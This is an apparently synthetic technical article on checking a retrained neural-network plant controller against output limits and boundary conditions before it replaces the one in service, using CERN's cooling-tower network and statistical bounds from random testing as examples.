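# Verifying a Retrained Neural Controller Against Boundary Conditions Before It Replaces the Operational Model

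## The neural controller, its retrained successor and the decision to replace it

A neural controller is a neural network that turns measurements of a physical process into control actions, such as a valve opening or a motor voltage, or into setpoints, the target values that other controllers try to hold. The process or equipment it controls is called the plant. Operators retrain such networks from time to time on newer data. Each retraining leaves them with the operational model, which is in service, and a candidate, which may replace it. Promotion means deciding to make that replacement and carrying it out. A bad output from the new network can overheat a machine or spoil a product, so engineers check the candidate before they promote it. The checks range from running some recorded inputs through the network to a mathematical proof about all possible inputs.

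### What a neural controller computes

The simplest neural controller is a fixed function, u = f(x). The input x is a list of numbers that gives the plant's current state and often the target value, and the output u is the action or setpoint. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a review by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, describes f as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of numbers, the weights, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function; the last layer outputs u. A training algorithm, not an engineer, determines how u depends on x, by adjusting the weights until the outputs match a set of examples or earn a good score. The weights then stay fixed, so the same input always gives the same action.

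In direct control, u goes straight to an actuator, the part that moves something. Fink and colleagues mention one example, a network at CERN that learns to steer a particle beam by trial and error.

Other networks only choose setpoints and leave moment-to-moment control to conventional controllers. In *Validate and Enable Machine Learning in Industrial AI*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe such a system, which their company, Petuum, sells to cement manufacturers. Its models predict the plant's operating variables and suggest setpoints, which the customer can let the system send to the plant's control system without human intervention. The system checks the raw readings before the models use them. If the readings fall outside preset bounds, ordinary control logic takes over because, as the company's engineers concede, a model trained mostly on normal data cannot handle every edge case.

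The third use is to imitate a better but slower controller, usually one based on model predictive control (MPC). At every step, MPC uses a mathematical model of the plant to compute the sequence of future actions that best meets an objective without breaking stated constraints. It applies the first of those actions, measures the plant again and repeats the computation, which can take far too long for a fast machine. In *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026) worked with a Furuta pendulum, a freely swinging rod on a motorised rotating arm, which the controller must swing up and balance. Their MPC made 1.4 decisions per second, and the network that imitated it made 1,000. Unlike MPC, a network that merely copies its actions gives no guarantee of respecting the constraints, so they had to add a safety filter behind the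 network.

### Why operators retrain it

Chemical plants change over time as catalysts lose activity, heat-exchange surfaces foul, and the composition of the feed shifts with the supplier. Rebello, Fontana and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption*, simulated how such a change affects a neural network that helps to run a unit separating methane from carbon dioxide. A packed bed in the unit holds back the carbon dioxide at high pressure and releases it at low pressure. The network predicts the methane purity and six other quantities from the feed flow and five operating settings, and an optimiser searches those predictions for the best settings, which become the unit's setpoints.

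When the carbon dioxide share of the feed rose from 40 to 50 percent, methane purity fell from 92.3 to 76.9 percent, below the specification of 90. The network still predicted 92.3 percent because feed composition was not among its inputs, so rerunning the optimiser would have returned the same settings. Rebello and colleagues then retrained the network on 43 new samples from the changed plant, and the next optimisation found settings that gave a purity of 90.3 percent.

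Slow wear is harder to notice than a sudden step, so they add up the relative shortfall in purity over successive cycles, I = Σ max(0, (r − y)/r), where r is the purity just after the last optimisation and y is the purity in each later cycle. Retraining starts when I reaches a threshold, which they set at 0.20. With a bed that gradually lost capacity, I reached the threshold after 47 cycles, when purity was 91.8 percent. Without retraining, purity would have fallen below 90 percent about 65 cycles later.

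Sometimes the data drift even though the plant has hardly changed. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) lists several causes: operators use the system in a wider domain than its designers intended, a subsystem that supplies inputs fails, or people change their behaviour in response to the model. A new operating regime is a good reason to retrain, but a failed sensor is a poor one because it should be repaired instead.

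Networks that imitate MPC are also harder to retune. An engineer can retune MPC online by changing a cost or a plant parameter, but De Baecke and colleagues note that an imitating network normally needs a new dataset and retraining from scratch when a parameter changes. *Fine-Tuning of Neural Network Approximate MPC without Retraining via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes an alternative in which a second network estimates how much the action should change per unit of change in each parameter, and the controller adds the resulting correction to the first network's output. The correction is linear, so it suits parameters near their original values. Each adjustment still makes the combined controller a different function, so a check on the old settings does not cover it.

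### Why the old test results do not carry over

A test result for the operational model applies only to that model, because retraining can change every weight in the network and produce a different function. In the gas-separation study, the retrained network kept the old layers and the old scaling of inputs and outputs so that it would work in the optimiser without further changes, but this compatibility gives no assurance about its outputs.

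Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Provably Safe Model Updates* that, without a guarantee obtained in advance, an updated model needs a complete re-evaluation before safety-critical use, even if the update looked harmless. They add that this is often impractical because it costs too much, takes too long, or requires old training data that are no longer accessible.

Catastrophic forgetting is the best-known way for a harmless-looking update to go wrong. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) defines it as the tendency of neural networks to lose previously learned information rapidly and drastically when they learn something new, and traces its first demonstrations to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990. It happens because training adjusts the weights to reduce error on the current data. If those data contain no examples of some older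 regime, the training objective does not penalise changes that ruin the network's behaviour in that regime.

Forgetting can also occur inside a running control system. *Real-Time Progressive Learning* (2023) considers a controller that learns while it operates, first tracking a repetitive path and then entering a new one. Some of the network's neurons serve both paths, and as the controller adapts to the new path, their weights drift away from the values that suited the old one.

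*Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) describes the most common remedy for forgetting, which is to store the examples and retrain the whole network, or perhaps its last few layers. *Optimal Protocols for Continual Learning via Statistical Physics and Control Theory* (2024) describes replay, in which the training algorithm mixes old examples in with the new. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, slowed down learning on the weights that mattered most for old tasks. These methods reduce forgetting but don't guarantee its absence. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues go further and compute a region of weight values within which a stated requirement provably holds, then pull any update back into that region. However, their requirement concerns an average over a distribution of data, so the network could still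 give a bad output on a rare input. In their experiments, the requirement was classification accuracy.

Suppose a neural network sets the opening of a cooling-water valve. Engineers measure its error as the average distance, in percentage points, from the opening that a slow but trusted optimiser would choose. The plant spends 98 percent of its time in normal running and 2 percent in cold starts.

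| | Error in normal running | Error in cold starts | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational model | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.02 |
| Candidate | 1.5 | 12.0 | 1.71 |

The average error falls by about 15 percent, but the error in cold starts quadruples. If a cold start calls for a valve opening of 25 percent and the equipment needs at least 20 percent, a candidate that errs 12 points on the low side opens the valve to only 13 percent. The average would improve even with much larger errors in cold starts: 0.98 × 1.5 + 0.02 × e stays below the current controller's average of 2.02 until e, the error in cold starts, reaches 27.5 points. If the engineers draw all their test data from a summer without cold starts, they see only an improvement from 2.0 to 1.5.

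Rebello and colleagues met a related problem with their ageing bed. They retrained the network in two ways, once on samples spread over the whole range of capacity that the bed had still to pass through, and once on samples at its final capacity. The two networks had nearly the same error on held-back samples, 0.57 and 0.51 percentage points of methane purity. Yet the settings chosen with the first network gave a purity of 88.6 percent at the end of the decline, below the limit of 90, where the network had predicted 95.4. The second network's settings gave 92.6. The held-back samples for the first network came from the same mixture of plant conditions as its training data, so a good score on them was no evidence about the one condition that the plant was heading for. (The second method needs someone to know the final capacity in advance, which is a lot to ask of a real plant.)

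### From new data to promotion, and back

Ashmore and colleagues divide the life of a machine-learning component into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. For a retrained controller, engineers start with new measurements from the plant and may add simulated data for rare or dangerous conditions. They set part of the data aside and train on the rest, either from scratch or from the operational model's current weights. They then check the candidate on data not used in training. If it fails, they get more data or change how they train it, and the operational model stays in service meanwhile.

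A passed check does not have to lead to promotion. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, a design from the US Navy's aircraft research centre at Lakehurst, keep two sets of weights, a reserved set and an active set that goes on learning. The active set replaces the reserved one only under three conditions:

1. A human supervisor approves, unless someone has switched that requirement off.
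2. The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
3. The current weights fail those standards, or they perform worse than the new ones and the system's settings allow replacement for the sake of performance alone.

A monitor also keeps a test dataset to detect forgetting. Goodman and colleagues tested the design on small images of rotated digits, so it is useful here as a pattern for deciding whether to replace the controller, but it provides no evidence about physical plants.

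Ashmore and colleagues give three ways to manage the switch to the retrained controller. The operator can put the system into a safe state during the switch, which for a vehicle means parked and empty. If the plant cannot stop, it can run two identical channels, so that engineers can update the backup while the other stays live and then swap them. The third option, available on some software platforms, is to replace the code while it runs. In every case someone has to rule out a corrupted or half-loaded file, as with any software update on an aircraft. Some operators add a period of shadow operation, in which the candidate receives live inputs while the operational model keeps control.

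After promotion the old weights should stay available, since returning to them is the quickest response to a problem. This safeguard is weaker than it looks, because the operator retrained after the plant had changed and the old version still fits the plant as it was. In the gas-separation case, returning to the earlier network would have brought back the settings that gave 76.9 percent purity. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) uses a different kind of controller as the fallback. When the neural controller proposes an action from which the plant could not recover, a baseline controller takes over, the network retrains in the background, and a decision module can later return control to it.

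### The question for the checks

Fink and colleagues distinguish functional requirements from safety requirements. For example, a functional requirement might say that a temperature should settle around 30°C, while a safety requirement might say that it must never exceed 60°C. The checks before promotion test a safety requirement, namely whether the candidate's output stays within its allowed limits for every input in the input domain. The input domain is the stated set of inputs over which the controller must behave correctly.

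The valve controller above has a lower average error than the operational model but breaks a limit, so whether a candidate performs better and whether it respects its limits are separate questions. A network that always answered "50 percent open" would never break a minimum of 20, but it would be useless. Performance is usually an average, which engineers can estimate from a sample. The limit applies to each input separately, and there are too many inputs to try. With only five measurements, each at 1,000 possible levels, the valve controller has 10¹⁵ different inputs, and a computer that evaluated a million of them per second would need about 32 years. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) therefore holds that safety-critical use requires guarantees that empirical testing alone cannot provide.

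## Boundary conditions and output limits

Any such guarantee has to start from an exact requirement. A boundary condition is a requirement that for every input in a stated set, the output stays in a stated allowed set. With f for the network, X for the set of inputs and Y for the set of allowed outputs, it reads

for all x in X: f(x) ∈ Y.

Fink and colleagues use this form for requirements that concern one pass through the network, without feedback from the plant. For the cooling-water valve, X could be all the readings that can occur while the equipment runs, and Y the openings from 20 to 100 percent. This requirement is an output limit, the simplest kind of boundary condition. An output limit sets a minimum or maximum on an output or its rate of change.

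Any x in X with f(x) outside Y is a violation, and a single violation makes the condition false, however rare the input or small the error. An opening of 19.9 percent violates a minimum of 20 percent just as an opening of 3 percent does, so engineers who accept small errors have to include the tolerance in Y.

Retraining changes f but not X or Y, so engineers can reuse the old limits on a candidate, but they should check X first. If they retrained because the plant now runs hotter, the old X may not cover the new temperatures, and the candidate could pass without anyone checking the inputs that prompted the retraining.

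### The cooling-tower controller at CERN

Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues wrote out requirements of this sort in *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (2023) for a network meant for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main particle accelerator. Cooling towers supply its cryogenics and other systems with cold water. Warm water enters a tower at the top and air enters from below. In ventilation mode, nozzles spray the water and a fan pulls air through. In showering mode, the nozzles spray with the fan off. In bypass mode, the water skips the spray.

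The controller has to keep the outlet water within strict temperature limits while using as little energy as possible. MPC can do this, but it needs more memory and computing power than a programmable logic controller (PLC) can spare. A PLC is a rugged industrial computer that repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its program and sets the actuators. CERN's engineers therefore tried a small neural network that imitates MPC. It has four hidden layers of eight neurons each and outputs a mode and a fan speed. In their 2023 slides, *Functional Safety, Formal methods and Neural Networks at BE-ICS*, Fink and Fernández Adiego list its three inputs as the supply temperature, the outlet temperature and the wet-bulb temperature, which is the lowest temperature water can reach by evaporation. They also describe the network as not yet deployed, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues call it an initial version.

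They set out six properties to check:

1. **Mode reachability.** For each of the three modes, some combination of temperatures leads to it.
2. **Fan-speed reachability.** Some input leads to a fan speed in each of four ranges: 0–20, 20–60, 60–80 and 80–100 percent.
3. **Fan-speed constraint.** In ventilation mode the fan speed stays between 60 and 100 percent.
4. **Monotonicity.** If the mode is ventilation and all the temperatures rise, the mode remains ventilation.
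5. **Softmax overflow.** None of the three mode scores is ever negative.
6. **Robustness.** A slight change in the inputs does not change the selected mode.

Each of the two reachability properties holds if a certain input exists, so neither is itself a boundary condition. Fink and colleagues therefore negate them. To find out whether the fan speed can fall between 20 and 60 percent, they check the boundary condition that the speed lies outside that range for every input. A violation is an input that produces a speed in that range, and if there is none, the network can never produce such a speed.

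The last step, a softmax, turns raw scores z₁, z₂, z₃ into shares, exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)). Exponentials are always positive, so a negative share can only mean that a number has overflowed the PLC's number format. A candidate with larger weights could fail the overflow property even if the program around it is unchanged.

### Limits on outputs, inputs and the plant

People use "boundary" for three different things in this setting, and the tower has an example of each.

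| What has limits | Example | Role in the check |
|---|---|---|
| The output | Fan speed from 60 to 100 percent in ventilation mode | Requirement on the network; defines Y |
| The input domain | First temperature reading from 20.0 to 25.0 | Assumption; defines X |
| The plant's state | Outlet water within its temperature limits | Requirement on controller and plant together |

The limits on outlet temperature are easy to confuse because the temperature is both an input to the network and the quantity that the tower must keep within limits. A temperature range that bounds X is only an assumption, so the check no longer applies if a reading falls outside it, but the network has not violated anything. The same range becomes a requirement when it limits the plant's state. Whether the tower meets that requirement depends on the weather, the heat load and many successive actions, so nobody can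 judge it from f alone. Fabiani and Goulart (2022), in *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations*, avoid the confusion by stating one set for the plant's state and a separate one for the control action.

Choosing the bounds of X takes some judgement. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues gave each temperature a fixed range in steps of a tenth of a degree, which makes 51, 41 and 131 possible values, or 273,921 combinations. Independent ranges are simple to write down, but they can include combinations that never occur, such as outlet water colder than evaporation could make it. A violation at an impossible input wastes some of the engineers' time, but leaving out an input that a failing sensor could produce is a worse mistake.

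### Kinds of limit

A fixed range is the plainest kind:

u_min ≤ f(x) ≤ u_max for all x in X.

Often the range depends on the operating mode. If an operator sets the mode, it is one more input, and engineers can split X into one set per mode and give each set its own range. In the cooling tower the network outputs the mode itself, so the limit ties two outputs together. With m(x) for the mode and s(x) for the speed,

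if m(x) = ventilation, then 60 ≤ s(x) ≤ 100.

The network selects the mode with the highest score, so a violation is any input for which ventilation scores highest and the speed is below 60 or above 100.

A limit on the rate of change protects valves and motors from sudden movements. If uₜ is the output at step t, it reads

|uₜ − uₜ₋₁| ≤ r.

A plain feedforward network has no memory of its previous output, so the check has to compare pairs of inputs. It must show that |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ r for all x and x′ in X that differ by at most d, the most the readings can change in one step. This holds whenever L × d ≤ r, where L is the Lipschitz constant, the largest value of |f(x′) − f(x)| / |x′ − x| over X. For example, if the water temperature can change by at most half a degree per step and the valve may move by at most 2 percentage points, a network that never changes the opening by more than 4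 points per degree meets the limit. Fabiani and Goulart note that L can be computed exactly, under mild assumptions, for networks built from ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative values and pass positive ones through. Neither network's own rate check covers the step at which the candidate takes over, because uₜ₋₁ then comes from the operational model and uₜ from the candidate.

Robustness has the same form, but the change in the input now stands for sensor noise or some other small disturbance:

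if |x′ − x| ≤ ε, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ.

Fink and colleagues point out that most verification tools handle this for one fixed x at a time, so a pass applies only near that x. For a choice of mode, the condition becomes m(x′) = m(x), which cannot hold everywhere if the network uses two modes, because inputs just either side of a switch get different modes. The tower's first and sixth properties therefore contradict each other if both are treated as pass-or-fail tests over the whole domain. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use the robustness violations more sensibly, as a map of the borders between modes for the control engineer to inspect.

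Monotonicity fixes the direction of the response:

if x ≤ x′ in every reading, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Under a monotonicity limit, for example, warmer water should open a cooling valve further and never close it. Rate, robustness and monotonicity limits each involve two inputs. They fit the original definition if the input is the pair (x, x′) and the output is the pair (f(x), f(x′)).

Process engineers worried about the direction of the response long before the current tools existed. They call the change in output per unit of input the gain, and a gain with the wrong sign a gain inversion. In *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network*, a paper from the early 2000s, Turner and Guiver gave ten reasons to keep neural networks out of any control system that directly affects a plant. One was that a gain inversion makes valves close when they should open. A method for training networks with gain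 constraints already existed, but they objected that it checked only "an extremely small sample of the input space" and guaranteed nothing elsewhere. The same objection applies to the valve controller, where a million checks would cover only one in a billion of the 10¹⁵ possible inputs.

Turner and Guiver's own design gets the sign right by construction. One of its building blocks is the function log(cosh x) + 1.1x, whose slope is tanh x + 1.1. Since tanh x lies between −1 and 1, the slope lies between 0.1 and 2.1 for every x, however far from the training data. Turner and Guiver worked for Aspentech, which sold a controller based on this design, and they criticized networks that model the plant inside a controller. Their argument about sampling doesn't depend on either fact and applies equally to a network that outputs actions. A proof over the whole of X answers that argument, whereas more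 spot checks do not.

### What a clamp hides

Engineers can enforce a fixed range without any proof by putting a clamp behind the network. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, write the clamp for a range from −1 to 1 as sat(r) = max{−1, min{r, 1}}. For the valve, with r for the network's raw output, it becomes

u = max{20, min{r, 100}}.

Now u lies between 20 and 100 whatever the network does. Even a network with random weights would pass a test of u against this range, so passing provides no information about the candidate.

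In a cold start, the candidate's raw output was an opening of 13 percent, where the trusted optimiser would choose 25. The clamp raises 13 to 20, which satisfies the minimum. A far worse network with a raw output of −400 would also end up at 20, so the clamped output can't be used to tell the two apart. The other limits don't reveal the problem either. As long as r stays below 20, u stays at exactly 20, so it meets the limits on speed, direction and sensitivity to noise even though it doesn't respond to temperature.

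Engineers therefore need to test r as well as u. They could require r to stay within a slightly wider range, such as 15 to 105, a test both of these networks would fail. Or they could count how often the clamp changes the output of the candidate and of the operational model over the same inputs. Limits that depend on the mode need more care because the clamp can enforce the wrong range. If the tower's network wrongly selected ventilation, the clamp for that mode would push the fan to at least 60 percent.

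Hard limits of this kind don't always mean that a controller has failed, though Turner and Guiver saw them as an admission of failure and asked whether anyone would feel safe in a car whose driver needed such protection. Every actuator has physical limits, and reaching them can be good control. Calafiore and El Ghaoui prove that for one simple unstable plant with hard actuator limits, a saturating neural controller achieves a lower long-run cost than any linear controller that stays within the limits. In a design like that, raw values beyond the clamp are normal, and the range for r should allow for them.

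### Outputs that obey every limit and are still wrong

Like the valve network that always output "50 percent open", a tower network that always output ventilation at 60 percent would satisfy the fan-speed constraint, monotonicity and robustness, and would fail only the reachability properties.

The six properties would still allow a less obvious fault. The monotonicity property applies to the mode, not the fan speed, so the network could run the fan at 100 percent on a cool day and slow it to 60 percent as the temperatures rose. This is the kind of gain inversion Turner and Guiver feared. A monotonicity limit on the speed would rule it out, provided someone is sure that the right speed never falls when the temperatures rise. Even then, the network could run the fan at 70 percent when the tower needs 90 without breaking any limit. Limits exclude only errors that somebody could specify in advance.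 To find other errors, engineers have to compare the candidate with a trusted controller or simulate the plant.

### Who writes the limits

Fink and colleagues describe a division of labour recommended by recent standards for machine learning in safety-critical systems, such as ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles. A functional safety engineer derives a high-level requirement from an analysis of the installation's risks. A control engineer turns it into a concrete specification, such as a safe temperature range. A specialist in formal methods then encodes the specification as a formula that a verification tool accepts. They usually repeat these steps several times before the formula is precise and correct, partly because the three professions use different vocabularies. The corresponding standard for the process industry, IEC 61511, does not yet cover neural networks in safety systems, so plant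 operators have to borrow guidance from other fields.

*The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, a NASA case study on industrial control benchmarks, traces part of the difficulty to the systems themselves, whose variables are real numbers that change over time and obey physical laws. NASA's answer is a tool called FRET, in which engineers write requirements in restricted English. Ádám, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Verification of Programmable Logic Controller Programs against Structured Natural Language Requirements*, connected it to CERN's own verification tool for PLC programs. A sentence in FRET has fixed slots for when the requirement applies, what triggers it, which component it binds, the timing and the required response. The fan-speed constraint could read:

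*In ventilation mode the controller shall always satisfy fan_speed >= 60 & fan_speed <= 100.*

FRET translates this into temporal logic, a notation with operators for words such as "always", "next" and "previous". The language can also refer to a value one step earlier, so it can express a rate limit.

Requirements written in restricted English can still be misread. If the engineer leaves out "always", FRET defaults to "eventually", and a fan that reached 60 percent once would satisfy the requirement. A sentence that begins "When the mode is ventilation, the controller shall immediately satisfy" applies only at the moment ventilation starts, because "when" in FRET refers to a condition becoming true. The fan could drop to 40 percent one step later without violating the requirement. The engineer can catch such misreadings in FRET's simulator by entering a sequence of values and checking whether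 the requirement counts as met.

### Missing and mis-stated limits

Specialists make these mistakes too. Several of the formulas that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues print for the cooling tower don't match their descriptions in words:

- The fan-speed constraint lacks a NOT, so it demands the state it should forbid, and a perfect network would fail it.
- That formula treats the speed as a fraction between 0.6 and 1, while the reachability formulas treat the same variable as a percentage.
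- Ventilation is mode 0 in the fan-speed constraint and mode 2 in the monotonicity formula.
- The monotonicity formula covers a single region, where the three readings exceed 23.6, 23.0 and 14.1. A wrong change of mode anywhere else would pass.
- The robustness formula requires the same mode in two successive cycles but puts no bound on how far the inputs move in between, so any network that uses two modes fails it.

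Some of these errors may appear only in the printed listing. The team confirmed a violation of the fan-speed constraint in a PLC simulator and published the code as *Verification of a neural network controller encoded on a PLC program*, so others can check. Still, the errors include formulas that are too strict and one that is too weak. People notice when a formula is too strict because good networks fail. The monotonicity formula is too weak, which is more dangerous because a bad candidate passes and nobody has a reason to look again.

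A missing limit is even harder to notice. The tower's fan should be off in showering mode, but none of the six properties restricts the fan speed in that mode. This is harmless if the PLC program ignores the speed output during showering, but the requirement then depends on that program, and someone should document it.

*Verifying PLC Programs via Monitors*, by Fink, Mavridou and colleagues, reports gaps in the written specifications of two CERN programs. The first is the safety program of a small proton accelerator that CERN is building for visitors. One requirement says the program may switch on the radio-frequency power only when a pressure switch gives the right signal. The program violated this requirement because the safety specification was incomplete. The consequences could have been serious, since the beam can lower the oxygen level and raise the ozone level in a confined space.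 In the second program, which hundreds of CERN installations use to switch equipment on and off, two violations turned out to be correct behaviour that the documentation had left out. The engineers could read the code of both programs to work out what the programmers had intended. They could not do this with a retrained network, because no programmer wrote its weights. If a candidate network breaks a limit, engineers have only the written requirement to judge it by.

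## Random test inputs and what a run without violations shows

The simplest way to check a candidate against its written limits is to run it on many random inputs. Engineers do this in four steps:

1. Choose a distribution, which fixes how often each kind of input comes up.
2. Draw n inputs from it. For a limit on pairs of inputs, such as a rate limit, draw n pairs.
3. Run the candidate on every input.
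4. Compare the outputs with the limits and count the violations.

Testers run the network on inputs drawn at random from a chosen distribution and count the violations. They use the count to estimate the violation probability, which is the chance that an input from that distribution gives a violation. The test requires only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works for a network of any size or design.

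Small domains don't need sampling because every input can be tested. A computer that evaluates a million inputs per second could run all 273,921 temperature combinations of the CERN tower in under a third of a second. At the same rate, testing all 10¹⁵ inputs of the valve controller would take about 32 years.

### Where the inputs come from

In uniform sampling, every value within an input's range is equally likely and the inputs vary independently. Engineers need only the bounds of the input domain, so they can test conditions that the plant has never been in. But uniform draws rarely hit small regions, and a region's share of the domain shrinks quickly as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a candidate goes wrong when each reading lies in one particular tenth of its range. With three inputs, this region fills one thousandth of the domain, and 3,000 draws have a 95 percent chance of hitting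 it at least once. With ten inputs, it fills 10⁻¹⁰ of the domain, and reaching the same chance takes 30 billion draws. A cold start, where the valve's plant spends 2 percent of its time, could be such a region, with all ten readings low at once.

Plant logs include cold starts as often as they happen and preserve the natural relations between readings, but they cover only conditions that have already occurred. If the operator retrained because the plant changed, most of the log describes the plant before the change. Rebello and colleagues had 43 new samples from their changed gas-separation unit, which is enough to retrain a small network but, as the arithmetic below shows, far too few to test one.

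A compromise is to draw test inputs uniformly but discard physically impossible combinations, so that the tests concentrate on inputs that could occur. This relies on somebody's rule for what is possible, and a broken sensor can produce combinations that the rule excludes, so engineers need separate tests for sensor faults.

The choice of input distribution matters because the same candidate has a different violation probability under each one. Suppose the valve candidate violates its minimum on one in ten cold-start inputs and nowhere else. If cold starts make up 2 percent of a full year's logs and none of a summer's, its violation probability is 0.2 percent on the year's logs and zero on the summer's. Under uniform sampling over ten input variables, it is 10⁻¹¹ if cold starts fill 10⁻¹⁰ of the domain.

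### The bound for zero violations

Let p be the violation probability. One random input passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Setting this probability to 5 percent and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a candidate has probability p of a violation on each independent random input, its chance of completing n tests without a violation is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives an upper bound. A candidate with a higher p had less than a 5 percent chance of a clean run, so after a clean run, engineers state with 95 percent confidence that p is no higher than the bound. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n. At 99 percent confidence, it is about 4.6/n.

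| Upper bound on the violation probability | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

With 43 clean tests, the bound is 6.7 percent.

The 95 percent means that the procedure rarely passes a candidate whose violation probability is above the bound. The chance that a passing candidate's violation probability is below the bound is not necessarily 95 percent, because that chance also depends on how good such candidates usually are.

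A controller that decides once a second makes about 31.5 million decisions a year, so a bound of 0.1 percent still allows up to about 31,500 violating decisions a year, or nearly nine hours' worth. To lower the bound to one expected violation a year, engineers would need about 94 million tests without a violation. A fast computer can run that many in a minute and a half. Recording that many inputs in a log at one reading per second would take three years, and most readings would be nearly identical to the ones before and after them.

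### When some tests fail

The violation rate can be useful even after a candidate has failed, for instance when engineers count how often a clamp has to correct the raw output. With k violations in n tests, the natural estimate of the rate is p̂ = k/n, and the textbook margin of error is 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). This margin is zero when k is zero, which wrongly implies that a run without violations proves the true rate is zero.

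The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this. Its lower end p_L and upper end p_U are the values at which the observed count would be just barely plausible:

P(k or more violations, if p = p_L) = 0.025,
P(k or fewer violations, if p = p_U) = 0.025.

Statistics software solves these equations with the beta distribution. The lower limit p_L is its 2.5 percent quantile with parameters k and n − k + 1, and the upper limit p_U is its 97.5 percent quantile with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Three violations in 3,000 tests give an interval from 0.02 to 0.29 percent. Such intervals contain the true value at least 95 percent of the time, often more, so they are somewhat wider than necessary.

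With no violations, p_L is zero and p_U is about 3.7/n. This is higher than 3/n because the interval assigns half of its 5 percent error to the lower bound. Engineers who care only about the upper bound can assign the whole 5 percent to it, which lowers it to about 3/n. A single violation in 3,000 tests then raises the upper bound from 0.10 to 0.16 percent.

### What the bound takes for granted

The formula assumes independent draws. Three thousand consecutive readings at one per second cover 50 minutes, during which the state of a slow plant may hardly change, so they amount to only a few tests. Engineers can draw readings from random times far apart, but for rare regimes the sample size is the number of separate episodes. If a log contains 40 cold starts and the candidate completes all of them without a violation, the bound on the share of cold starts with a violation is 7.2 percent, regardless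 of how many readings each one contains. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) disputes that a Bayesian assessment needs to assume independence, but the simple formula does need that assumption.

The test inputs must also not have been used to train the candidate. Ashmore and colleagues call for a verification set produced independently of the training data, and they allow it to include deliberately chosen cases. Such cases can reveal faults that random inputs miss, but they cannot count towards n because they are not random draws from the distribution.

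The bound also assumes that the test inputs have the same distribution as the inputs in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that the reliability of ordinary software is always specific to an environment, and they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. Engineers can still adjust the bound if they know how much the two distributions differ. If no input is more than W times as likely in use as in the test, the violation probability in use is at most W times the one in the test, and the bound becomes 3W/n. For example, if cold starts make up 2 percent of the test inputs and 20 percent of the inputs in a hard winter, W is 10, and a bound of 0.1 percent becomes 1 percent. If the test contained no cold starts, no value of W meets this condition, so the method gives no bound.

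Engineers should test the exact version of the candidate that will control the plant, after any rounding of the weights to fit a PLC. The weights must then stay fixed, because further learning would produce a network that hasn't been tested.

Finally, the check has to be correct. If it reads the clamped output, or uses a formula as weak as the monotonicity formula for the CERN tower, a bad network can pass any number of random tests. Engineers can test the check by building violations into a network and seeing whether the check reports them.

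### Testing one candidate after another

When a candidate fails, engineers retrain and test again. Suppose every candidate's violation probability is just above the permitted level, so that each has a 5 percent chance of passing on fresh random inputs. The chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, so the team will probably promote an unsafe network even though each test was sound. Candidates with higher violation probabilities are less likely to pass. If the permitted level is 0.1 percent and the true violation probability is 0.2 percent, a candidate has a 0.25 percent chance of passing 2,995 tests, and the chance that at least one of 20 candidates passes is about 5 percent.

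If engineers retrain the controller until it passes the same test inputs, those inputs have become training data, and the bound no longer applies.

Ordinary software has the same problem. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a demonstration in which the software must handle a set number of random demands without failure. If it fails, fixing the fault and starting again from zero may not be conservative, because the failure is evidence about the process that made the software. Ignoring that evidence can overstate the next version's reliability.

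Engineers can keep the total risk at 5 percent by dividing it among the tests, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent. With 20 planned tests, each can have an error allowance of 0.25 percent. A test with allowance α needs about ln(1/α)/p random inputs without a violation to support an upper bound of p on the violation probability. For a bound of 0.1 percent, reducing the allowance from 5 percent to 0.25 percent roughly doubles the number of inputs, from 2,995 to 5,989.

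Often nobody knows how many updates a controller will need. The k-th candidate can then have an allowance of 0.05/(k(k + 1)), because these allowances never add up to more than 5 percent. For a bound of 0.1 percent, the first candidate needs 3,688 tests without violations and the twentieth needs 9,032. The count k has to include failed candidates, since they make retrying risky.

Other steps that rely on samples also need a share of the allowance. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate their requirement on a data distribution from a finite sample, so their otherwise provable guarantee has some probability of failure, for which they calculate a worst-case bound.

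### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Some industries require failure rates far below one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini quote a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil airliners, though it excluded software faults. Over 30 years, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this requirement would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure.

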